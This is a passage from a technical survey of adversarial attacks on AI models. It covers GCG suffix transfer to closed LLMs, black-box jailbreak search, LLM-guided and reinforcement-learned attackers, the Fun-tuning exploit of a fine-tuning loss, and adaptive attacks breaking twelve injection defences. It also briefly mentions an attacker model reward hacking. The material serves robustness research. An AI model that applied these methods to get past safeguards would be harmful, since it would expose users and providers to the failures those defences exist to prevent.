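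An attacker may also not need gradients. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that gradient-free search alone can break many image defences, and they count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Language model defences have also been overestimated. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which were originally reported to have an attack success rate near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and they generally recommend methods that work directly on text instead of using gradients.

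A component without a usable gradient should be judged by whether it blocks every signal that helps an attacker choose a better input, or only the naive gradient, which the attacker gets by differentiating the system as it stands. Other useful signals include a substitute gradient, an average over many runs or a change in the output.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that only the naive gradient is blocked. An attack that takes one large step may beat one that takes many small steps, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one. Random guessing may find successful inputs that the gradient attack missed. It is also a sign if allowing larger changes doesn't help the attacker, or if the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes. They warn that some cases may show none of these signs.

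### Ruling out masking in recent work

Räber and colleagues had to rule out masking when they tested neural networks that compress and rebuild an image before it reaches a classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, with two of these networks. The attacks took ten gradient steps and could change each colour value by at most 8 levels.

| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, realistic setting |
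| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.7 | 61.7 |
| Gradient of the classifier alone | 27.2 | 57.4 |
| True gradient through the whole system | 78.7 | 23.9 |
| BPDA, straight-through | 3.2 | 50.8 |
| BPDA, trained substitute | 0.02 | 26.6 |

Hyperprior seems to give perfect protection when the attack uses its true gradient. But an attack that ignores the defence does far better, and one that uses a trained substitute breaks it almost completely. In a separate test, Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise, and the attack did about as well as before.

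For CRDR, the true gradient worked better than the substitutes, which suggests that masking does not explain its resistance. CRDR was still not very robust. On a sample of 5,000 images, increasing the attack from 10 to 400 steps cut its accuracy from 24.4% to 6.5%. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstructions make attacks harder. With changes of at most 4 levels and 400 steps, accuracy was 19.2% in the realistic setting and 7.7% in a less realistic one.

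Designers of new defences still run such checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks that its defence weakens as attacks get longer and stronger. *DRIFT* (2025) compares substitute gradients with slopes measured by slightly changing the input, and finds that they nearly agree. This agreement is good evidence that the substitute gradients are accurate near the starting image, but not that following them leads to the best attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) acknowledges that its design obfuscates gradients, so it uses smooth substitutes and a gradient-free attack in its evaluation and reports the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks.

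Language models can have random gradients too. In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) adapted GCG to diffusion language models, which start from a blank response and fill in its tokens over many rounds. They used the attack to try to make correct answers to trivia questions less likely. It barely affected the two diffusion models tested, while ordinary GCG, run for the same number of steps, sharply reduced the accuracy of two conventional models.

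On one diffusion model, the gradients were about five times as large as on the conventional model paired with it, so they were not too small, but their direction depended heavily on which tokens the attack happened to hide. Yadav and colleagues used only one random sample for each gradient, so averaging over many might have helped the attack. They claim resistance only to short suffixes found in this way, and cite another attack that jailbreaks diffusion models nearly 100% of the time.

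*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with defences that randomly mask or replace tokens before checking a prompt for harmful content. A variant of GCG broke most of the non-random defences it was tried on, but the measured robustness of the random ones stayed above 60% against a 20-token suffix. The true figure is probably much lower, because 20 tokens are enough to change a harmful request into a safe one. An attack only gives an upper limit on robustness, so the paper recommends also calculating a lower limit that holds against every attack within the stated rules.

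## Transferring attacks from open models to closed ones

An attacker who cannot get a closed model's weights can run GCG on an open surrogate and add the resulting suffix to a prompt for the closed model, which requires only text access. Researchers first saw this kind of transfer between image classifiers.

The method relies on an argument with three premises:

1. The surrogate and the target share a weakness, so some suffixes work on both.
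2. The search finds one of these suffixes, and not one that exploits a quirk of the surrogate.
3. Any filters around the target let the prompt in and the answer out.
4. Therefore the suffix works on the target.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, describe the relation between the models and the search in terms of sets. Let A be the set of prompts that jailbreak the surrogate, B the set that jailbreak the target, and S the part of A that the search can reach. If the search is equally likely to end at any prompt in S, then

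chance of transfer = size of (S ∩ B) ÷ size of S

A low transfer rate can be caused by the search rather than by differences between the models. Suppose 1,000 suffixes work on the surrogate and 200 of them also work on the target. A search that could reach all 1,000 would produce a transferable suffix 20% of the time. If the loss function confines the search to 100 of these suffixes, and only two of those work on the target, the chance falls to 2%, although the models haven't changed.

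### Universal suffixes and ensembles

A universal suffix is one that works on many different requests. An ensemble is a group of surrogates that the attacker optimises against together. Zou and colleagues combined the two by adding up the losses over every surrogate m and every request j:

minimise over s: Σₘ Σⱼ −log pₘ(yⱼ | xⱼ, s)

The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with the full set.

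Both methods are meant to stop the search from exploiting quirks. Suppose one suffix has a loss of 0.1 on one surrogate and 4.0 on another, while a second suffix has losses of 0.9 and 1.0. An attacker who used only the first surrogate would choose the first suffix. The ensemble attack compares the totals, 4.1 and 1.9, and chooses the second suffix, which seems more likely to work on a model the attacker can't inspect.

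A universal suffix also saves the attacker from running a new search for each request. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. When the surrogate and the target were the same model, it succeeded on 98% of them on Vicuna 7B and 84% on Llama 2 7B Chat.

Not every suffix generalises this well. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced GCG's effect to information that flows from the suffix to the last few tokens before the model's reply. The more strongly a suffix dominated the model's processing there, the more requests it worked on. They used this finding to make GCG suffixes up to five times as universal in some cases, without extra computation, and to build a defence that at least halved the attack's success.

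GCG can add up gradients across an ensemble only if its models split text into the same tokens, and such models are often closely related. For this reason, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, could not combine Google's Gemma models with Llama 2. An attack optimized on closely related models may depend less on the quirks of any one model but still depend on quirks they all share.

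### The dispute over universal transfer

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes built on small open models could jailbreak several leading commercial models. They built two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on 388 requests that they had not used to build the suffixes.

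| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of several suffixes succeeds | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

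In the highest figures, a request counts as broken if any of four suffixes worked (the three short ones and the joined one). For PaLM 2, the team also checked eight answers per suffix, so the 66.0% allows up to 32 tries per request. The paper's text gives slightly higher best figures for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%).

The evidence for larger ensembles is mixed. Adding Guanaco raised the ASR on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. Only one suffix came from the larger ensemble, so luck in a single search could explain part of either change. Joining the suffixes also lowered the ASR on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the long input and responded with a request for clarification.

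Meade and colleagues tested the claim of universal transfer more widely in 2024, on 13 open models. They used three ensembles that had produced transferable suffixes in the earlier work and built three suffixes on each. To judge the answers, they used Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as harmful or harmless. They also subtracted the harmful answers that each model gave without any attack:

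ΔASR = ASR with the suffix − ASR without it

If a weakly trained model answers 30% of harmful requests without an attack, a useless suffix can appear to transfer with an attack success rate of 30%.

Some suffixes worked on MPT 7B Chat and Guanaco 7B, but the average ΔASR was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B. Developers had trained all three with preference optimisation, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Building the suffixes on models trained this way didn't help. Suffixes built on Llama 2 7B Chat failed on the 13-billion-weight version, and those built on the larger version failed on the smaller one.

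The two sets of results are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They disputed that GCG reliably produces suffixes that work across most models, but said they were not claiming that none exist. They also used a stricter judge and more varied requests, and put more weight on models trained with preference optimisation.

Many of the attacks failed even on the models used to build them. Suffixes built on Llama 2 13B Chat had an average ΔASR of only 4 percentage points on that same model. Of the three suffixes built on an ensemble of both sizes of Llama 2, two drew no harmful answers from either model. Each search had a 24-hour limit, and a longer one might have found stronger suffixes to transfer.

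A model's refusal of ordinary harmful requests was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Meade and colleagues trained the original Llama 2 7B, before any safety training, to imitate the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat. The resulting model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests across five test sets, but GCG broke it within the first few steps. Suffixes also transferred much more easily to Koala 7B and another model trained to imitate example answers than to Llama 2 7B Chat.

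### Overfitting to the surrogate

A search overfits when it keeps improving the attack on the surrogate in ways that do not help on other models. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this while optimising a suffix on four models. In the first half of the search, the loss fell and the ASR on closed models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and the ASR on closed models began to fall. An attacker who watches only the surrogate's loss would not see when transfer starts to decline.

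The loss can encourage overfitting to the surrogate. GCG optimizes a suffix to make the surrogate begin its response with one exact string, though the attacker would accept many others. Yang and colleagues found that models have strong tendencies in details such as line breaks and bold type. Much of the suffix may therefore go toward overcoming the surrogate's formatting habits, which other models don't share.

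Their prompt tells the model in plain words how to begin its answer, so the optimised text no longer has to force that opening. Their loss counts only the first few tokens of the opening, so the model can format the rest in any way. They also put the optimised text before the request instead of after it.

Yang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct as the surrogate and tested each attack on 200 requests. The table gives the average ASR, in percent, over three runs.

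| Model | GCG | With both changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (surrogate) | 31.5 | 85.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 31.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8 | 72.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B Chat | 24.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 2.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| Average of the seven targets | 18.4 | 50.3 |

Much of the improvement came from a stronger attack on the surrogate. The average transfer rate and the surrogate's ASR rose together, with the transfer rate at 58% of the ASR before the changes and 59% after. With Llama 2 7B Chat as the surrogate, however, this ratio rose from 40% to 64%, so those suffixes seem to have become less specific to the surrogate.

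A better test of overfitting is to vary how much of the opening the loss covers. When Yang and colleagues made the loss cover the whole opening, the ASR fell from 85.2% to 71.8% on the surrogate and from 21% to 2.5% on Llama 2 7B Chat, a well-defended target. On Qwen2, a weaker target, it stayed at about 87%.

The plain instruction about how to begin may account for some of the gains. With the instruction and the full-length loss, the average transfer rate was still 44.8%. Shortening the loss without the instruction gave 14.1%, which is lower than ordinary GCG. Zou and colleagues had earlier tried a similar instruction without optimised text, and it succeeded 13.1% of the time on GPT-4. Yang and colleagues achieved a similar 13.5%, but the two teams used different versions of GPT-4, different requests and different judges.

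### Why related models share weaknesses

Zou and colleagues suspected that their attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was a partial copy of that model. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between a model and its distilled copy. Zou and colleagues proposed testing the idea by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4.

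Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, carried out a test of this kind on open models. They began by measuring how similarly 20 models, with between 0.5 and 70 billion weights, represent text internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly, which they called its neighbours. They then compared the lists from two models:

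similarity = neighbour pairs on both lists ÷ neighbour pairs on either list

If the models agree on 40 of the 100 neighbours of each prompt, the similarity is 40 ÷ 160, or 0.25. Using harmless prompts keeps the measure from depending on how the models refuse.

Angell and colleagues also applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers per prompt from every model. They measured a jailbreak's strength as the average score a judge gave the ten answers, then checked how well its strength on one model predicted whether it would work on another. The prediction was never poor for highly similar models. Some dissimilar models also shared jailbreaks, so low similarity did not guarantee protection. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights.

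Something else that similar models have in common could have caused these correlations, so the team made three surrogate models more similar to chosen targets. They trained each surrogate on its target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and mixed in the surrogate's own refusals of harmful ones to preserve its safety training. In one case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours out of 100. In all three cases, GCG suffixes built on the distilled surrogates transferred better than those built on the originals.

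This is good evidence that similarity helps to cause transfer, though it comes from only three pairs of models, all of them open. It also means that an attacker may be able to build a better surrogate without sending the target a harmful request. However, distillation between models of the same family barely changed their similarity, so the method seems to have limits.

A shared base model gives an attacker this similarity without extra work, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and the new model inherits many of its internal representations. In *One Leak Away*, Tan and colleagues used the base model's representations of a prompt to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version that their predictor had not seen. For versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, the predictions were about 75% accurate or higher when they used representations from the deeper layers.

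Sharing a brand name is weaker evidence that two models are similar than sharing a base model. The two sizes of Llama 2 Chat have different weights throughout, and Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer of attacks between them. Hofer and colleagues found partial transfer within the Qwen family, but their injections succeeded less than 2% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the shared weakness itself. They built 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four open models and measured what the suffixes did to the model's refusal direction. This is the average of a model's activations on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, and it roughly captures what makes the model refuse. If a is the activations for a request, aₛ the activations once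 the suffix is added, and v the refusal direction,

push = a · v − aₛ · v

A suffix that lowers a request's score along this direction from 5 to 2 has a push of 3. The size of the push most consistently predicted whether a suffix would work on requests it was not built for. Raising the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 4 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the one the suffix was built for mattered much less.

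Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on a single model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For suffixes moved from Llama to Qwen, a larger push was again associated with success, but too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama to show a pattern. They also changed GCG's loss to favour a larger push. On Llama 3.2, this raised the success rate over all pairs of suffixes and requests from 1.4% to 2.1%, so increasing the push is far from enough to produce a universal suffix.

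The difference between the two directions suggests that attackers should use a well-defended surrogate, because attacks that break it may also break weaker models. But a well-defended surrogate is harder to attack. The choice of surrogate also made little difference in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), in which Biswas, Nishino and colleagues extend their work on exponentiated gradient descent. Suffixes built on Llama 2 succeeded on 21.0% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 20.0% for suffixes built on the less resistant Vicuna.

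### Newer targets and their filters

Biswas and colleagues report "limited success" on GPT-4o mini and several Claude models but give no figures, so readers cannot tell whether the attack failed almost completely or just did worse than on GPT-3.5. They suggest that newer training methods or architectures may make models more resistant.

Their results on open models are also hard to interpret because they give no ASR for requests without a suffix. Suffixes built on Llama 2 succeeded on 47.0% of requests to Mistral 7B, while the same method succeeded on only 20.5% of requests to Llama 2 itself. Mistral may have answered many of the requests with a weak attack or none.

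Filters add to the uncertainty about closed models. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface seemed to block some prompts before they reached the model, while the API did not. They sometimes got past the block by using a word game to replace key terms in the request. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a filter can still detect their attack by checking for improbable sequences of words. A suffix optimised only against a surrogate model has not been adjusted to evade such a filter.

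Angell and colleagues recommend using separate classifiers as filters for a related reason. If an attacker can copy a model's weaknesses by training another model on its harmless answers, more safety training may not remove the problem. A separate classifier does not share the model's representations, and its operator can update it independently. They did not test such classifiers in their experiments.

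### What a failed transfer leaves open

A failed transfer shows that one input did not work on one version of a system, with whatever filters the provider was running at the time. Companies can also block published attacks without announcing it. Zou and colleagues shared their results with the companies before publication and expected the examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues gave two reasons for drawing few conclusions from closed models, which were that providers may have patched them unannounced and may run unknown filters.

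It is worth checking whether the attack worked on the surrogate, and how good the search was, before drawing any conclusion about the target. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested universal suffixes on a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist prompt injections. Ordinary GCG had an attack success rate of 0%, even with the same computation as a stronger variant that reached 75.3% on a single attempt. In a black-box transfer test, the suffix from ordinary GCG again had a 0% success rate, while the stronger variant's suffix reached 63.9%.

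The number of searches also matters. If one search in five produced a suffix that works on the target, an evaluator who ran three independent searches would miss the weakness about 51% of the time (0.8³), while an attacker could keep searching.

A suffix that fails may also be close to working. Zou and colleagues took the requests on which their attack had failed against GPT-3.5, and one team member reworded each in at most 30 seconds. The attack then succeeded on nearly all of them.

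## Attacks that use only a model's outputs

An attacker whose suffix fails to transfer to a closed model can still send prompts to that model and learn from the answers. If the model returns scores, the attacker can use them to see whether an edit to the prompt helped, but if it returns only text, they need another way to tell which of many refusals came closest to success.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

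With score access, an attacker can estimate the slope of the loss by raising one input value at a time by a small amount δ, a method called finite differences:

rate for value i ≈ (loss with value i raised by δ − original loss) ÷ δ

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Estimating the full gradient takes 150,529 queries, one for the original image and one for each value, and the attacker needs a new estimate for every step. Ten steps would take about 1.5 million queries, whereas an attacker with the weights would need ten forward and ten backward passes.

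A tiny δ may leave the returned probability unchanged if the API rounds it, but a large δ makes the estimate of the slope at the starting point less accurate.

Randomised estimates need far fewer queries because they change every value at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, measures the loss a short way to either side of the input x along that direction, and averages the results over many directions:

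gradient ≈ average over u of [(loss(x + δu) − loss(x − δu)) ÷ 2δ] × u

If the entries of u are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, this average approaches the true gradient as the number of directions grows. With n directions and d input values, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(n ÷ (n + d)). A short step based on the estimate lowers the loss by about this fraction of the largest fall possible for a step of that length. With 1,000 directions and 150,528 values, the fraction is about 0.08. The attacker therefore uses 2,000 queries to make about 8% of the progress that a full estimate would allow, but the full estimate needs 75 times as many queries. This is about six times as much progress per query. Changing blocks of neighbouring pixels together reduces d and saves more queries.

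Neither method works directly on prompts, which consist of whole tokens, so attackers on text have to search.

### Random search with token probabilities

A score-guided random search starts from a harmful request with a suffix attached. The attacker replaces a few of the suffix's tokens at random, queries the model and reads the probability of the desired opening to its response, or of that opening's first token. They keep the change if the probability rose, undo it if not, and repeat. A rise from 0.1% to 0.13% is useful feedback, even though the model would almost certainly refuse in both cases.

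Without GCG's gradient to narrow down the token replacements, an attacker uses most queries to test changes that don't help. If one random change in 200 lowers the loss, 100 improvements take about 20,000 queries. The search also stalls if the API lists only the 20 most likely tokens and the one the attacker wants ranks 50th, because the attacker has no score to improve.

Attackers can avoid that by starting from a prompt that already makes the model fairly likely to agree. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a well-known attack that Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published in 2024 because someone has to write this prompt. *TrailBlazer* (2026) calls that attack's suffix search surprisingly effective, but warns that black-box searches can waste queries when feedback is sparse.

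### Interfaces that return scores

Providers have become less willing to return token probabilities. In early 2025, according to *Fun-tuning*, Cohere and GooseAI returned probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, and some other providers returned none. The usual format gives the log probability of each token the model wrote and of a few alternatives at each position (OpenAI, *Using logprobs*, 2023).

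OpenAI's reasoning models are more restrictive. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports, quoting an error message for the GPT-5 series, that reasoning models do not support log probabilities. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them from those two models by turning reasoning off. An attacker could do the same, but a prompt that works with reasoning off may fail with it on. On Google's forum, the user who started *Get logprobs at output token level* reports that the Gemini API rejected requests for log probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash and seemingly every other model they tried. These are users' reports about particular models, and a provider can change its interface at any time.

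Fine-tuning services can leak a similar signal. Several companies let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples, and report the training loss so that customers can see whether training is working. *Fun-tuning* used this loss to attack Google's Gemini models. Each training example paired a prompt containing a candidate injection with the response the attacker wanted. The attacker set the learning rate, which controls how far training moves the weights, close to zero. The model hardly changed, so the reported loss was roughly what an attacker would have computed from token probabilities.

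Google's service shuffled the examples, so the team did not know which loss belonged to which candidate. They designed a training set that let them recover the order approximately. The signal was noisy but good enough to guide a greedy search. The finished injections had an ASR of 65% to 82%, depending on the Gemini model, and transferred fairly well between Gemini models.

The team reported the attack to Google in November 2024. In April 2025, Google restricted the learning rate to rule out such small changes and required at least four examples in each batch, so that customers could no longer match a loss to a single input. Both restrictions also give honest customers less control. The team argues that this conflict between security and usefulness is hard to avoid, because developers need detailed training measurements for the same reason attackers want them.

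### Attacks led by a language model

With text-only access, an attacker can have another language model read the target's answers and suggest what to try next. In PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model scores the answer. The attacker model then uses the answer and score to revise the prompt. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) describes PAIR as coaxing the target with persuasion strategies that PAIR's designers specified in advance.

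TAP extends PAIR into a tree search. The attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt, and a judge discards those that have drifted from the original request before they reach the target. TAP then branches again from the prompts whose answers scored highest. This takes more calls to the attacker and judge models, but wastes fewer queries to the target.

Both attacks need few queries compared with GCG. The title of the paper that introduced PAIR refers to jailbreaking in twenty queries. They succeed less often against models that developers have hardened against attack, and extra queries don't help much there. When Limbach and colleagues raised PAIR's limit from its default to 512 answers per request, its ASR on 40 requests rose from 57% to 85% on Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 5% to 12% on a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called Circuit Breakers. Limbach and colleagues attribute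 this kind of limit to the attacker model's fixed weights, because the model can react to a refusal during one conversation but retains nothing from it afterwards.

Prompt injections pose another difficulty, described in *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026). A jailbreak can succeed by degrees as the model becomes more willing to help, but an injection often has to make an agent call a particular tool with exactly the right recipient and message. A more compliant answer may therefore be no closer to the goal.

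### Genetic search

A genetic search keeps a pool of attempts instead of revising one. It picks a few, makes altered copies, tests them on the target, and adds the best to the pool. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) makes the alterations. It receives some of the best earlier attempts and some random ones, with the target's responses to them, and writes eight new candidates at a time.

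A pool can easily fill up with near-copies of one promising prompt. To prevent this, the search sorts candidates into a grid by length and by how much they differ from the rest, and keeps only the best in each cell. A short prompt can then survive alongside a stronger long one and may later lead to a better prompt. The team also tried a simpler design with a single pool and doubted that the choice matters much.

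The scoring probably matters more. If each candidate scored either 1 for success or 0 for failure, the search would be little better than guessing until the first success. A separate critic model therefore rates each response from 1 to 10. The search could use up to 800 queries per test case but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Results varied a lot between runs, so several short searches might have found more than a single long one.

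### Reinforcement learning and rare successes

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights, so that prompts like those that worked become more likely in future. Most recent attacks use a method called GRPO. The attacker model writes a group of prompts for the same goal, each gets a reward, and the method compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage of a prompt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

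Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every prompt in a group fails and scores zero, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the group. Suppose a group has eight prompts, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, so more than 99% of the queries are wasted. With a 30% chance per prompt, about 94% of groups would contain at least one success. Reinforcement learning therefore works best against targets that the attacker can already break fairly often.

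One remedy, used by the agent attack RL-Hammer according to *PISmith* (2026), is to train the attacker against a weak model and a defended one together. Early successes on the weak model give the attacker something to learn from, but it may learn tricks that the defended model resists.

Chen and colleagues use comparisons instead. Their attack, AutoInject, keeps the best suffix so far and asks GPT-4o-mini whether each new one looks more likely to succeed. The probability that GPT-4o-mini assigns to "yes" becomes part of the reward, so two failed suffixes can still get different scores. This depends on GPT-4o-mini predicting well which suffixes will work on the target, which it may not do. Once actual successes start to appear, AutoInject gives them more influence.

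With 260 queries per test case, AutoInject reached an ASR of 58.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best of six hand-written templates. On GPT-5 nano, it reached 11.5%, compared with 1.6%. Part of the difference arises because the templates were fixed, while AutoInject allowed many attempts per test case. But AutoInject also reached 21.9% on the hardened Meta-SecAlign 70B, where none of the templates succeeded.

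A judge can also give partial credit for promising attempts that fail. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained an attacker to talk an agent into harmful tool calls, using a judge that rewarded coherent strategies whether or not they worked. Without this reward, the attack success rate on the hardest test cases fell from 67.0% to 58.5%, so the attacker could still learn a lot from real successes alone.

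Partial credit can also mislead the attacker. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, trained a small network to choose how a helper model should rewrite a prompt, for instance by shortening or expanding it. One version gave partial credit, with a reward equal to the similarity between the target's answer and a reference answer. The other gave a reward of 1 if the similarity exceeded 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The table shows the ASR in percent.

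| Target | No attack | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8 | 32.4 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0 | 31.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3 | 63.1 | 46.4 |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8 | 59.2 | 49.4 |

Partial credit did slightly better on the Llama models and clearly worse on the other two. It also did better in every test with a filter around the target. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that all-or-nothing rewards are too rare on targets that refuse often, while on easier targets partial credit distracts the attacker from real success. This fits the arithmetic above, but the advantage on the Llama models is within the margin of error. The ASR is also a rough measure, because an answer counted as a success if it resembled the reference and contained no refusal words, and some references may themselves have been refusals.

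Adding five ways of rewriting prompts to the original five made the attack less effective, probably because the network had to learn about more choices from the same amount of feedback.

Training an attacker with reinforcement learning takes many queries. *Heads of Security* (2026) trained each of its RL-Hammer attackers for 1,240 steps with 80 attempts per step, or 99,200 attempts. Once trained, such an attacker can write prompts for new goals with little extra work. Comparisons that give every method the same small budget can therefore understate what reinforcement learning can do. In *AutoDojo* (2026), two reinforcement-learned attackers did better against nearly every defence when they received the full training their designers published. AutoDojo's own attack still did best against eight defences.

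The attacker may also earn the reward without achieving the real goal, which is known as reward hacking. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues let their attacker choose both a target phrase and the text around it. It learned to repeat the phrase many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. It scored highly, but the score was almost useless for judging the defence.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

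Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with genetic search, reinforcement learning, gradients and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to succeed.

| Defence | How it works | Attack chosen | Best automated result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search, human | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search, human | Above 95% |
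| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning, gradient | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search, human | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | Search, human | 90% |
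| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | Search, human | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | Search, human | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | Search, human | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | Search, human | 95% |

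The figures for the four filters are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search reached an ASR of 76% against MELON without a description of how the defence works. When the team supplied one, the search found injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the ASR rose to 95%.

With no defence, the search succeeded on 75% of test cases when the underlying model was GPT-5 Mini and on 100% when it was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ASR on GPT-5 Mini was 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The team expects more parallel searches to raise these figures, but did not run them. They also did not test defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the injection could not have succeeded in most of their test cases. They note that such defences suit only some tasks.

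The team matched attacks to defences and used several benchmarks, so these results are not a controlled ranking of methods. RPO was the only defence that faced two automated methods, and the attack success rate was 98% for reinforcement learning and 96% for GCG. The attacks also received different feedback. Reinforcement learning needed score access because its rewards depended on the probability of the target text, while the search received the confidence scores of the filters it attacked.

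For the human attacks, the team ran an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. Shorter successful injections earned more points, which encouraged people to keep looking after their first success. Most submissions failed, and the success rate against GPT-5 with the Protect AI filter rounded to 0.0%. However, at least one participant beat each challenge.

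On some models, submissions succeeded more often with a defence than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, 9.3% succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. Different people, with different amounts of practice, may have attacked the two versions, so the filter did not necessarily help attackers.

In the 29 scenarios used in both the contest and the automated search, the search succeeded on 69% within 800 queries, while the human participants collectively succeeded on 100%. That comparison favours the humans, since a scenario counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, while the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. A good human attacker was therefore about as effective as the search, and much of the humans' collective advantage may have come from having many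 different people try.

### A proposed standard test

AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, lets researchers compare defences for image classifiers on equal terms. In June 2026, Limbach and colleagues proposed a counterpart for jailbreaks in *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*. They object that the attacks of Nasr and colleagues need manual adjustment for each defence, a lot of computation and proprietary models. Their attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), needs only the target's text output and runs unchanged against any combination of model and filters.

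The attacker in IHO is a diffusion language model that fills in a 32-token prompt for each harmful request. It writes many prompts, the target answers them, and a judge called StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. IHO then pairs prompts that scored well with prompts that scored badly on the same request. The attacker trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which for a good prompt p⁺ and a bad prompt p⁻ minimises

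−log σ(β × [log(π(p⁺) ÷ π₀(p⁺)) − log(π(p⁻) ÷ π₀(p⁻))])

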